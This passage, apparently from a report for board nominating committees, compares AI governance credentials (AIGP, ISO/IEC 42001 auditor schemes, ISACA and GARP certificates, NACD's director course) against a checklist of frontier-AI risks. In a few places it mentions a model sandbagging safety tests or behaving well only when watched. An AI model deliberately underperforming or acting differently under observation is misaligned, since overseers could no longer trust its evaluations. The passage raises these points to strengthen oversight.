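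The association has also begun to define jobs in AI governance. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* sorts the work into eight types, based partly on job advertisements from the first seven months of 2026, and covers executives responsible for oversight in a separate part. Casovan hopes a later version will match these roles to education, but writes that the market has to mature first. For now the framework does not connect the AIGP to any executive's job, and a director's job differs from an executive's because directors supervise the executives.

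Frontier boards are therefore one of the niches the exam leaves out. A nominee who holds the AIGP has probably learned what an impact assessment is for, how the AI Act sorts systems by risk, and why monitoring continues after launch. That helps a nominee who has spent a career in finance or retail, and the committee can skip the introductory questions. But the committee still has to ask about all eight subjects on the checklist, because passing the exam is not evidence that the nominee has studied any of them.

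## ISO/IEC 42001 auditor training and certification

A nominee who audits AI management systems may look better prepared for the board of a frontier AI company than one who has passed a general exam such as the AIGP. Auditors question managers and ask for proof of their answers, which is also much of a director's job. How much that experience helps depends on what these auditors check. They audit against ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO published in December 2023. PECB released its scheme for certifying the auditors a year later.

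### What the standard requires

An AI management system consists mostly of people and records. It sets out who may approve a model, what they must check first, and where they write it down. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001, which have the same headings as ISO's standards for quality and information security. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes them as a cycle in which the organisation plans, acts, checks the results and corrects what went wrong.

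| Clause | Subject | What a frontier developer might show an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context | A statement of which activities the system covers, such as training models |
| 5 | Leadership | An AI policy from senior management, with named people responsible for it |
| 6 | Planning | An assessment of AI risks, a plan for treating them, and an assessment of effects on people and society |
| 7 | Support | Budgets, training records and up-to-date documents |
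| 8 | Operation | Evidence that staff carried out the planned assessments |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Internal audit reports and minutes of management reviews |
| 10 | Improvement | A log of failures, their causes and the corrections |

Annex A adds 38 controls under nine objectives. A control is a specific measure, such as recording where training data came from. According to *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, the controls cover policy, roles, impact assessment, system life cycle, data, transparency and third-party relationships. The organisation chooses the controls it needs and justifies what it includes and omits in a document called the statement of applicability. Two companies with the same certificate may therefore have different controls in place.

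The organisation also sets its own risk criteria. Clause 6.1 requires it to distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but doesn't specify the threshold. Two developers could both meet the standard even if one halts a release when the model gives a novice any measurable help with a pathogen and the other halts it only when the model can guide the novice through the whole process.

Annex C lists sources of AI risk, including model drift (a model becoming less accurate as conditions change) and lack of explainability, which affect almost any company that uses AI. A frontier developer can add biological weapons to its risk assessment, and the impact assessment is broad enough to include mass harm. An auditor might challenge a developer that left such risks out, but could not cite a clause that names them.

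### One audit from start to finish

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether staff do what the documents describe and whether it works.

PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Candidate Handbook* includes a practice scenario set in stage 1 of an audit. The auditors visit "Company A", an AI firm, and read its policies, risk documents, procedures and forms. Some documents lack version numbers and approval dates. The auditors also observe the use of personal protective equipment, but they don't thoroughly assess the firm's technology. They give their conclusions orally. Candidates must say, among other things, how to classify the missing details if Company A hasn't supplied them by stage 2, and whether an oral report was enough.

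A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. Auditors classify each one as major or minor, which affects whether the company gets its certificate. It is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it doesn't. An auditor may also note an "opportunity for improvement", which the company can ignore.

Suppose Company A corrects its paperwork and moves to stage 2. It released 20 models last year, and the auditors ask for the impact assessments of five. If one is missing because a manager was on leave, the finding is probably minor, and the certifier can accept a plan to correct it. If four are missing, the process has broken down and the finding is probably major. The certifier must then verify that the company has fixed the problem before issuing a certificate. People who took no part in the audit decide whether to issue it.

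At the yearly surveillance visits, auditors check whether the corrections have lasted and re-examine parts of the system. They carry out a fuller audit before the three years end.

But suppose all five assessments exist, and each concludes from a two-day test that the model gives no serious help with weapons. If the company's procedure requires a test but doesn't say how long or how hard it must be, staff have followed the procedure. The standard sets no minimum for either. A good auditor might suggest longer tests, but the company could refuse and still receive its certificate.

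### PECB's lead auditor certification

PECB's lead auditor exam has 80 multiple-choice questions and lasts three hours. The pass mark is 70%, or 56 correct answers. PECB divides the questions into seven domains and states the level of thinking each one tests.

| Domain | Questions | Level tested |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and concepts of an AI management system | 12 | Comprehension, application and analysis |
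| AI management system requirements | 8 | Comprehension, application and analysis |
| Audit concepts and principles | 16 | Evaluation |
| Preparing an audit | 9 | Comprehension, application and analysis |
| Conducting an audit | 19 | Evaluation |
| Closing an audit | 7 | Comprehension, application and analysis |
| Managing an audit programme | 9 | Evaluation |

The exam tests auditing more than AI. Five of its seven domains are about auditing itself, and they account for 60 questions, more than a candidate must answer correctly to pass.

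The PECB exam tests judgement more than the AIGP exam does. PECB classes 44 questions, or 55%, as tests of evaluation, a level that most of IAPP's questions don't reach. But all 44 are in the auditing domains. They test whether candidates can judge how well someone ran an audit, and a candidate could be very good at that without being able to judge the quality of a test for dangerous capabilities.

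The outline requires candidates to know the principle of "benefit of the doubt", which is a poor fit for catastrophic risk. In auditing, it usually means that an auditor who lacks evidence of a failure doesn't record one. That is fair to a company facing a finding about its paperwork, but a board deciding whether to release a model may need to act without definitive evidence of danger, as Anthropic did when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

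The experience requirements are better evidence than the exam. A Lead Auditor needs five years of professional experience, including two in AI management, and 300 hours of audit activities. The hours can come from internal audits, audits of suppliers or certification audits. But the same exam also leads to three other grades:

- Provisional Auditor, with no experience
- Auditor, with two years of experience and 200 audit hours
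- Senior Lead Auditor, with ten years, seven of them in AI management, and 1,000 audit hours

The standard is only three years old, so most of a Senior Lead Auditor's experience in AI management must predate it. A nominating committee should ask which grade a nominee holds and what the audited companies did with AI, because 300 hours spent auditing banks that use chatbots is different experience from the same time at a company that trains models.

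Without a course, the exam costs $1,000 and the application $500. Candidates may bring the standard and their course materials to the exam. If they fail the first attempt, they must wait 15 days to retake it. Certification lasts three years, and a Lead Auditor renews it by reporting 90 hours of professional development and paying $120 a year. The accreditors that recognise PECB are in the US, the UK and South Korea, and a committee would need to check whether their recognition covers this scheme.

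BSI, the UK's national standards body, teaches a five-day alternative called *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Lead Auditor*. The first day and part of the second cover audit theory. Learners then practise opening meetings, document reviews, interviews and reports, partly through role play, and take an exam on the fifth day. BSI recommends prior knowledge of the standard and of AI concepts, but its outline lists no required years of experience, so the credential appears to be a course certificate. One session, which includes a video, covers auditing "top management". Practice in questioning senior people about their own responsibilities would help prepare learners for something directors need to do.

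### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

In July 2025 ISO supplemented its general rules for certifiers with ISO/IEC 42006, which sets further requirements for those that certify AI management systems. The final draft that ISO (2025) put to a vote has sections on conflicts of interest, staff's technical competence, proof of an auditor's knowledge and experience, and the use of outside experts, plus a compulsory annex on how long an audit must take. The annex limits how far certifiers can compete by offering shorter audits.

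BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that the standard sets the expertise needed for each role in a certification and links that expertise to the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 that the person will audit. Certifiers must now comply with the standard to be accredited for this work.

The skills needed for these audits are spread across a team. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), lists technical AI skills, auditing, ethics, law and knowledge of the client's industry, and says that one person doesn't naturally have them all. A lead auditor may therefore have relied on a colleague for every technical judgement. A nominee who led an audit of an AI developer should be able to explain who assessed the technical evidence and what the nominee did when that person was unsure.

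The lawyer Sam De Silva, a member of BSI's AI committee, told ICAEW that ISO/IEC 42006 should give boards confidence that auditors have examined AI management systems "with consistency and depth". Consistency is a reasonable expectation because certifiers now share rules on competence and audit time. Depth is less certain at a frontier developer, because the standard applies to audits of any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI. A team qualified to audit a hospital's diagnostic software may include nobody who can assess a test of whether a model gives dangerous help with pathogens. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of tech policy, warned that people sometimes mistake the standard for one that covers every kind of AI audit.

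### The coverage score

On the coverage checklist, PECB's lead auditor outline scores 6 out of 16 and BSI's course outline scores 5. Neither outline names any of the eight subjects.

| Checklist subject | Nearest wording | PECB | BSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weapons and cyberattacks | PECB: clauses 4 to 10, which include risk assessment; BSI: impact assessment | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Loss of control | The same | 1 | 1 |
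| 3. AI-driven AI research and internal use | None | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Tests for dangerous capabilities | PECB: the AI system life cycle; BSI: impact assessment | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Safety frameworks and decisions to halt | PECB: clauses 4 to 10; BSI: risk treatment plans | 1 | 1 |
| 6. Theft of model weights | None | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Duties specific to frontier developers | PECB: "regulatory frameworks" | 1 | 0 |
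| 8. Unlikely but extreme losses | PECB: clauses 4 to 10; BSI: impact assessment | 1 | 1 |

PECB's score of 6 is generous, because four of those points depend on the risk assessment inside the clauses that candidates must know. The outline itself never lists AI risk as a topic. It lists only audit risks, such as the chance that an auditor misses a problem. Counting only the outline's own words would give a total of 2, with 1 point each for subjects 4 and 7.

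PECB also certifies Lead Implementers, who set up the management system that auditors later examine. The Lead Implementer outline covers typical AI risks, risk assessment and the EU's risk categories, and it also scores 6 with no subject named. PECB intends the certification for executives, among others, so it may also appear on a nominee's CV.

Both PECB exams are supervised and test some judgement, but not on any subject on the checklist. A lead auditor can still bring useful habits to a board. If told that the company would have stopped a launch had the results been worse, an auditor will ask to see where that limit was written down, when, and who approved it. Those are good questions about a safety framework, but a director also has to decide whether the limit was sensible, which the training doesn't cover.

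### When a frontier developer holds the certificate

Anthropic's certificate appears to be current. A normal three-year cycle starting from the January 2025 announcement would end around January 2028. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows an ISO/IEC 42001 entry that was new or renewed on 21 October 2025, and Anthropic lists the standard on a help page among the credentials it maintains.

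OpenAI holds one too. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that both companies have accredited certificates covering model development as well as products. This scope is wider than that of AWS's certificate, which matters because a certificate for products alone would give no information about how a company trains its models.

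Schellman, the certifier, had to determine whether Anthropic's management system met ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic says the system includes "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". An auditor can confirm that the company has a testing procedure and that staff followed it in the cases sampled, but doesn't have to repeat the tests or try to make the model misbehave. Schellman did its first audit before ISO/IEC 42006 existed, although later visits may have followed it.

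A company's procedure might require it to test whether a model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. The auditors find a report dated before the launch, the right manager's signature, and a note that the result was below the company's threshold. These records would be in order even if the testers had given up too early, the model had recognised the test and held back, or the company had set its threshold too high.

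According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that a process for dealing with AI risks has been audited, but not that "any particular system is safe, lawful or fair". The certificate also gives no presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act, because that presumption will come from separate European standards. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which covers AI in physical systems such as robotaxis, proposes a separate technical diagnosis alongside each audit finding, because the certification audit doesn't assess the safety of the machine.

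Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists external certifications and pre-deployment testing under separate headings. A board should keep them separate too, and should not accept a certificate as management's answer to a question about a test result.

### What frontier AI auditing would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that do examine the models. Independent experts would get deep access to a developer's confidential information, verify its safety claims and evaluate its practices. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour (including loss of control), information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. The first three areas include checklist subjects 1, 2 and 6.

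Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the company as a whole, as ISO's auditors do. They warn that an auditor may otherwise examine the best-behaved public product and miss a riskier model that staff use internally, so they propose examining models, computing hardware and governance together. They define four levels of assurance, and recommend the first as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

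| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What auditors examine | The management system within the certificate's scope | One AI system and the decisions about it | One or more systems and the company's wider practices |
| Tests of the model | None required | The auditors' own tests for dangerous capabilities | Extensive attacks, repeats of some company tests, and checks for deliberate underperformance |
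| Time | Visits over a three-year cycle | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more |
| What they may miss | Weak tests and badly chosen thresholds | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2. Audits at levels 3 and 4 would involve continuous access and be designed to catch a company trying to deceive its auditors. Neither level was feasible as of January 2026.

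The proposal also differs from ISO certification in how long a result lasts. An ISO certificate normally stays valid between yearly visits, and a developer may release several models in that time. Brundage and colleagues want conclusions to lapse when a material change undermines them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, their auditors would assume the worst.

Bodkin and colleagues also want to test people. They slightly overstate the gap in ISO/IEC 42001 when they object that it doesn't address whether staff understand what they are building, since clause 7 requires an organisation to make sure its people are competent and to keep evidence of it. But a training record is weak evidence that someone understands a particular experiment, especially when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent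 auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help, as a student defends a thesis. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a new credential for auditors, though neither proposal includes an equivalent for directors. The credential's basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Holders could add endorsements in specialities including capability evaluation, alignment, control, information security, cybersecurity and biosecurity. A syllabus based on that list would name at least subjects 1, 2 and 4 on the checklist, which neither PECB's outline nor BSI's does. It would still train people to audit a developer, whereas a director would need only enough of it to question the auditors.

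### The case for a management system

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can reply that a safety framework depends on the routines that the standard's auditors check. A framework might promise that the company will test every model before staff use it widely and stop work if the result exceeds a threshold. For that to happen, someone must know that a new model exists, order the test, receive the result and have the authority to stop the work. Someone else must notice if any of these steps fails. Without such routines, a developer with excellent biologists could discover a danger and still release the model.

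Brundage and colleagues partly support this view, arguing that information about governance helps an auditor decide how far to trust everything else the company provides, and that a culture of cutting corners can be a sign that safeguards are missing. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) finds that outside checks on frontier developers are largely confined to narrow technical questions. It describes internal audit, which clause 9 also requires, as an independent check on governance and risk management that reports directly to the board. This gives directors a source of information that doesn't pass through the managers responsible for the launch.

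The argument is sound, but it supports having a working management system rather than the certificate. A developer could run such a system well without paying a certifier. A company can also follow its procedures perfectly while using a threshold that is far too high. Brundage and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's finding that the Chernobyl disaster resulted from flaws in the reactor's design as well as from human errors and violations of operating rules. Better management might have prevented the errors, but the design would still have been dangerous.

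It is also too early to know whether certified developers keep their safety commitments better than others. Accredited certification began only in 2024–2025, and *LAAF* calls the evidence on adoption thin.

For a board, the audit report is more useful than the certificate. It lists the nonconformities, and later reports show whether the company corrected them. A director with lead auditor training would know to ask for these reports and how to read them. If the same failure appears two years in a row, such as releases made before the risk assessment was finished, the board has reason to doubt that management will follow its own safety framework.

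## AI risk, audit and security credentials from ISACA and GARP

Two professional associations now sell AI qualifications to people who already work in risk, IT audit or security. ISACA, which has more than 195,000 members in those fields, offers one qualification for each field. The Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP), whose main qualification is for financial risk managers, offers a certificate called Risk and AI. A nominee who has run a bank's risk department could easily hold one of these four qualifications. Risk managers have to decide which dangers deserve the board's attention, which is closer to what a frontier developer's directors need than the work of an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, who checks whether a company follows its own procedures.

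### Advanced in AI Risk

ISACA opened the exam for its Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR) certification on 15 April 2026. According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIR exam?*, the exam has 90 questions in three domains. The question counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| Domain | Share | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk governance and framework integration | 37% | About 33 |
| AI life cycle risk management | 21% | About 19 |
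| AI risk programme management | 42% | About 38 |

AAIR candidates need proven experience in IT risk or advisory roles, plus one of 25 existing certifications, according to ISACA's *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals*. ISACA's published list for candidates has 27 entries, 13 of them accountancy titles. These requirements are much stricter than the AIGP's, which has no entry conditions, but an accountant with a background in IT advice could meet them without having worked on AI.

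ISACA also lists 23 tasks that the exam tests. Four of them are close to a board's work:

- including AI risk in the company's risk reports, with the board named as one of the readers
- judging uses of AI against the company's risk appetite, meaning how much risk it is willing to take to reach its aims
- developing a risk management framework that includes acceptable levels of risk
- assessing human oversight "at critical decision points"

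In the first of these tasks, the AAIR holder writes the report and the director reads it. If a report rates the risk of model misuse as "amber, stable", a director who has prepared such reports knows how staff arrive at "amber" and how much they could have disagreed about it. That experience helps, but the director still needs to know what evidence should turn the rating red.

The task on human oversight could matter a lot at a frontier developer. If an AI agent proposes 400 changes a day to the code that trains the next model, and one engineer must approve them all, the engineer will soon approve changes without reading them. An AAIR holder should be able to spot that problem. A model that behaves well only when it detects that someone is watching is a harder problem, and nothing in the outline refers to it.

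"Safety" appears once in the outline, in a task about working with colleagues on "ethics, bias, privacy, safety" and environmental, social and governance issues. If ISACA spread its questions evenly over the 23 tasks, this one would get about four, covering safety and all the other subjects. Any safety questions might be about a warehouse robot or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice rather than catastrophic risk.

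Seven of the tasks involve adding AI to something the company already has, such as its incident plans, staff training or change management. This is sensible for most employers, because a separate process for AI would soon be neglected. But the faults of the existing process then affect how the company handles AI risks, and in one case the fault is serious.

### How a risk register can miss a catastrophe

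One AAIR task is to add AI risk to the "existing risk register", a company's list of its risks, usually with a score and a responsible person for each. ISACA's outline doesn't prescribe a scoring method, but many companies multiply 1-to-5 scores for likelihood and impact.

Imagine a frontier developer with two risks on its register. All the numbers in this example are invented.

- Pricing errors: the company's chatbot quotes wrong prices ten times a year. Each time, refunds and staff time cost the company $200,000, and nobody else loses anything.
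- Biological attack: each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the company's model helps someone start an epidemic. This would cost the company $1 billion in lawsuits and lost sales, and cost everyone else $1 trillion.

On the company's scales, likelihood scores 5 for anything that happens several times a year and 1 for anything rarer than once a century. Impact scores 2 for a loss between $100,000 and $1 million and 5 for any loss above $100 million. The chatbot's pricing errors therefore score 5 × 2 = 10 and the biological attack scores 1 × 5 = 5, so the board's summary lists the chatbot first.

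The risk manager notices that the register counts only the company's own losses, so she adds the $1 trillion. The attack's score doesn't change, because its impact was already rated at the top of the scale. She then goes back to counting only the company's losses, but drops the scales and multiplies each loss by how often it is likely to happen. Pricing errors still come first, at $2 million a year against $1 million for the attack. The attack comes first only when she makes both changes.

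| Method | Pricing errors | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from 1 to 5, company's losses only | 10 | 5 |
| Scores from 1 to 5, everyone's losses | 10 | 5 |
| Expected yearly loss, company's losses only | $2 million | $1 million |
| Expected yearly loss, everyone's losses | $2 million | About $1 billion |

Even if the true chance of an attack were 1 in 100,000 rather than the estimated 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be about $10 million a year, still five times the loss from pricing errors. The original register would score the attack 5 in either case, because its likelihood scale doesn't go any lower.

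Risk managers can reasonably reply that a competent risk department doesn't rely on the register alone. In scenario analysis, staff suppose a bad event has happened and work out how it came about, who would have noticed and what would have stopped it. They don't need to agree first on how likely the event is. Banks do something similar when they test whether they could survive a deep recession. A risk appetite statement can also set a limit that no ranking overrides, such as "we will not release a model that gives a novice serious help in making a pathogen".

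AAIR covers both methods. Its largest domain includes identifying and assessing risk scenarios, and several tasks refer to risk appetite or tolerance. The outline gives "threats, vulnerabilities, and attacks" as examples, but someone has to supply the scenarios, and a risk manager from an insurance company would probably think of leaked customer data, a biased claims model and a supplier that fails. A manager who has never heard of a model deliberately underperforming in a safety test won't write a scenario about it. The AAIR outline doesn't mention such behaviour, so a pass is no evidence that the holder would think of it.

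Risk appetite is also a poor measure of what is acceptable to outsiders when they bear most of the loss. A company can reasonably decide how much of its own money to risk, but the people who would die in an epidemic haven't agreed to any level of risk. The AAIR tasks are mostly about working within limits of this kind, but the board usually approves the appetite statement, so a director has to judge whether the limit itself is right.

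### What the audit and security credentials add

ISACA launched Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) in 2025 for experienced auditors. It requires candidates to hold its own auditing certification or one of the accounting and auditing titles it lists. The exam has 90 questions, each with four options and "one best answer", and lasts two and a half hours, according to ISACA's exam guide. Candidates sit it under supervision and may not bring notes or study materials. ISACA can revoke the certification of a holder who breaks its code of ethics.

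The largest domain, AI operations, has 46% of the questions and covers testing, supervision of AI systems and response to incidents. AI governance and risk has 33%, and auditing tools and techniques has 21%. In the task list reproduced in Global Knowledge's *ISACA Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*, 21 of the 23 tasks begin with "Evaluate". Directors also judge other people's work, and the task of evaluating whether the organisation has decided who owns each AI risk, control and decision would suit them particularly well. At a frontier developer, that task should lead an auditor to ask who has the authority to stop a launch.

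Another AAIA task is to make sure that AI systems are "aligned to business objectives". A model can meet that standard without being aligned in the AI safety sense, so a nominee who has "assessed AI alignment" should explain which kind.

Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) is for people who already manage information security. Candidates must hold CISM or CISSP, both established security certifications, according to ISACA's *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management*. O*NET OnLine, a US database of occupations, lists a three-year renewal period in its entry *Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM)*. The exam's 90 questions cover governance (31%), risk management (31%) and technologies and controls (38%).

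AAISM mainly adds practical security work, such as finding weaknesses in AI systems, designing protections and handling incidents from containment to recovery. It doesn't mention the theft of model weights. The closest of the 22 tasks in ISACA's *What is covered on the AAISM exam?* are listing and classifying the company's AI assets and designing a security architecture for AI. A training provider's outline, Applied Technology Academy's *ISACA Advanced in AI Security Management* (2025), comes slightly closer by including controls to "protect AI models and data".

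ISACA describes the risk domain as being about the "enterprise-wide adoption of AI", and a company that rents its models from a supplier has no weights to steal. An instructor could still discuss weight theft under any of these headings, but an AAISM holder's earlier career is better evidence on this subject than the exam. A nominating committee could ask whether the nominee has ever protected something that an attacker needed to copy only once, and what kind of attacker the defences were meant to stop.

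Many organisations seem to be weak at incident handling. ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 professionals in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. When asked how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% said within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. ISACA (2026) separately reported that 59% of European respondents did not know. Only 12% of all respondents said their organisation had a documented shutdown process that it tests regularly (ISACA, 2026). When asked who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm, respondents most often named the board and executives (28%).

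The poll measures what individuals know, so a privacy manager may have answered "don't know" about a process that the operations team practises every month. ISACA also used the results to promote its three AI credentials. The respondents came from organisations in general, where halting an AI system usually means switching off a product that has gone wrong. The board of a frontier developer may also have to postpone a release or stop a training run before anything has gone wrong, and a tested shutdown process helps with those decisions only if someone is willing to use it.

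### GARP's Risk and AI certificate

The Risk and AI certificate (RAI) is the only one of the four credentials with existential risk in its published curriculum. Existential risk usually means a threat of human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation.

GARP classes the RAI as a certificate, not a certification. Its *RAI FAQs* tells holders not to call themselves "RAI-certified", since GARP's only certification is its Financial Risk Manager title. Candidates need no work experience and continuing education is voluntary, but the supervised exam has 80 multiple-choice questions and lasts four hours. GARP's *RAI Certificate* estimates 100 to 130 hours of preparation, at least three times what the IAPP recommends for the AIGP.

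Much of that time goes on how AI works. The curriculum is set out in GARP's *2026 年 RAI の学習ガイドと学習目標*, the Japanese edition of the 2026 study guide:

| Module | Share of exam |
|---|---|
| 1. Introduction to AI and risk | 5–15% |
| 2. Tools and techniques | 25–35% |
| 3. Risks and risk factors | 15–25% |
| 4. Responsible and ethical AI | 15–25% |
| 5. Data and AI model governance | 15–25% |

Module 2 explains how models learn, how language models are built and why their performance is hard to measure. It also covers the trade-off between catching more true cases and avoiding false alarms. That would help a director question a claim that the filter for dangerous biology requests works, because a stricter setting stops more attackers but also turns away more students and researchers.

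Existential risk comes up in module 3. GARP's *2026 年 RAI 受験者ガイド*, the matching guide for candidates, lists eight topics for the module:

- bias and fairness
- explainability and transparency
- autonomy and manipulation
- safety and well-being
- reputational risk
- existential risk
- global trends, challenges and risks
- risks from using generative AI

The module accounts for 12 to 20 of the 80 questions. If GARP divided the module's questions evenly among its eight topics, existential risk and global risks would each get about two questions, or 2% to 3% of the exam.

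The real share may be lower. The study guide gives ten learning objectives for the module. Four are about fairness and bias, one is to describe global challenges and risks related to AI, and another covers risks to human autonomy, safety and well-being. Existential risk appears in the module's introduction but in none of the ten objectives, so GARP could set an exam with no questions on it. Most of the objectives are to explain or describe something, which is less than a director has to do with a disputed test result.

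The rest of the programme is closest to a bank's concerns. The study guide says that module 5 concentrates on finance because regulators formally supervise that sector. The optional case studies, which the exam doesn't cover, include loan defaults, credit scoring and mortgage repayments. Most of the advisory committee members profiled in GARP's *RAI Program and Exam* work in finance or at universities. One member, the ethicist Carina Prunkl, previously worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risks.

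Module 5 teaches candidates to record AI applications in a model inventory, a list of the models a company has in use. This banking practice would also be useful to frontier developers. A developer with a complete inventory could tell its board which unreleased models staff were already using and who had approved each one. GARP revises the curriculum every year, so candidates who sit the exam in April 2027 may study a different version.

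### The coverage scores

AAIR, AAISM and the RAI each score 8 out of 16 on the coverage checklist, and AAIA scores 7. None of them includes any of the eight subjects by name. Each cell below gives a shortened version of the closest wording in the outline, and the score.

| Checklist subject | AAIR | AAIA | AAISM | RAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weapons and cyberattacks | Risk scenarios: 1 | Impact on humans: 1 | AI threat landscape: 1 | Global risks: 1 |
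| 2. Loss of control | Human oversight: 1 | Supervision of AI: 1 | Human oversight: 1 | Existential risk: 1 |
| 3. AI-driven AI research and internal use | AI use cases: 1 | None: 0 | AI used across the organisation: 1 | Model inventory: 1 |
| 4. Tests for dangerous capabilities | Testing and validation: 1 | Testing techniques: 1 | Testing of AI: 1 | Model validation: 1 |
| 5. Safety frameworks and decisions to halt | Risk tolerance levels: 1 | AI policies: 1 | Risk thresholds: 1 | Model governance policies: 1 |
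| 6. Theft of model weights | Asset management: 1 | Access management: 1 | Asset inventory: 1 | Cybersecurity: 1 |
| 7. Duties specific to frontier developers | Laws and regulations: 1 | Legal compliance: 1 | Regulatory requirements: 1 | Regulatory environment: 1 |
| 8. Unlikely but extreme losses | Risk appetite: 1 | AI risk management: 1 | Risk assessment: 1 | Existential risk: 1 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

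As with the AIGP's 8, these totals come entirely from general headings. The points for subject 3 have the weakest support. None of the outlines mentions AI that speeds up AI research, and a stricter reader would give all four credentials a 0 there, for a total of 7 each.

The RAI's score is the most open to dispute. Existential risk scores 1 here because it is an outcome, while the checklist mostly covers how a catastrophe could happen and what a company can do to prevent it. A course could spend its whole session on existential risk debating whether machines will ever outthink people, and never mention a safety framework. A reader who thinks the topic names subjects 2 and 8 would score the RAI at 10, clearly ahead of the AIGP and the auditor courses as well as ISACA's three.

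For a nominating committee, the most valuable part of an ISACA credential may be the work experience candidates need before they can apply. Someone who has spent ten years telling executives about risks they would rather ignore has practised one of the hardest parts of a director's job. To test what that experience doesn't show, the committee can ask the nominee which scenarios should be at the top of a frontier developer's risk register, and who would bear the losses in each. An answer that covers only data leaks, biased outputs and fines would suit most companies but omit the risks specific to frontier developers.

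## AI oversight courses for company directors

Director courses start closer to what a frontier developer needs than ISACA's and GARP's exams do, because they are for people who read board reports rather than people who prepare them. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US membership body, says in *AI Governance Education* that its AI courses help board members "ask sharper questions" and evaluate management's approach. Those are sensible aims for any board, but how well a course serves a frontier developer's board depends on which of management's decisions it teaches directors to question.

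### Reading a course outline

A course's advertised hours can overstate the time directors spend on it. The University of Sydney advertises a total commitment of 50 hours for its *AI Fluency for Directors Sprint*, which it runs with the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD). Three optional live sessions account for four and a half of those hours, and the rest is self-paced study and a project. Fitting 50 hours into two and a half weeks would take 20 hours a week, which is a lot for anyone with another job, so some participants probably do much less.

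Retake rules matter as much as the pass mark. The Governance Institute of Australia's *AI Governance, Risk and Oversight* (2026), the outline of a six-hour course, sets a pass mark of 75% for its multiple-choice quiz but allows unlimited attempts. Someone with a 20% chance of passing each time, who learns nothing between attempts, would have a 36% chance of passing within two attempts, 67% within five and 89% within ten. Passing would be easier if the same questions came up again.

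The outline's wording shows whether the course treats AI as something the company uses or builds. "Adoption", "procurement" and "use case" suggest a company that gets its AI from a supplier. An outline for developers would mention training runs, release decisions or model weights. "Deployment" could mean either, so the surrounding words matter. The Governance Institute of Australia defines AI governance in terms of "acquisition, deployment and oversight of AI systems within an organisation", which describes a user. Cambridge Judge Business School's *AI Governance for Boards and CXOs* lists trustees of organisations "deploying or procuring AI systems" among its intended audience.

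### NACD's certificate, module by module

NACD's *Effective AI Oversight for Directors Certificate Program* is a self-paced, 22-hour online course in ten modules. Directors have up to six months to finish it. NACD (2025) announced the course in December with its partner, Carnegie Mellon University's Heinz College. It costs $3,995 or $4,495 for members, depending on membership type, and $4,995 for everyone else.

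| Module | What it covers | Checklist subjects it could include |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Program overview | The course's structure and goals | None |
| 2. Enterprise data management | Data practices that AI depends on | None |
| 3. Data and AI strategy | How AI fits into company-wide change | 3 |
| 4. Data-driven decision making | Using analytics in board decisions | None |
| 5. Demystifying AI | AI technologies and their applications | None |
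| 6. Data and AI infrastructure | Systems and resources needed to deploy AI | None |
| 7. Role of the data and AI leader | The board's oversight of that leader | None |
| 8. Responsible AI governance | Accountability, transparency and fairness | 5 |
| 9. Securing AI | Making AI systems safe and reliable | 1, 2, 4, 6 |
| 10. Putting the pieces together | Turning the lessons into practice | None |

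The course scores 8 out of 16 on the coverage checklist and names none of the checklist's subjects. Six points come from the modules and two from the course description, which mentions AI's regulatory implications (subject 7) and the ability to manage risk (subject 8).

Four of the eight points depend on module 9. "Safe" could cover weapons, loss of control and tests for dangerous capabilities, and "securing AI" could cover stolen weights. If the ten modules are equally long, module 9 lasts 2 hours 12 minutes, so each of the four subjects would get 33 minutes at most. The launch announcement calls the topic "AI system security", which suggests that ordinary cybersecurity takes up much of that time. A stricter reader could reasonably remove the points for subjects 1, 2 and 3.

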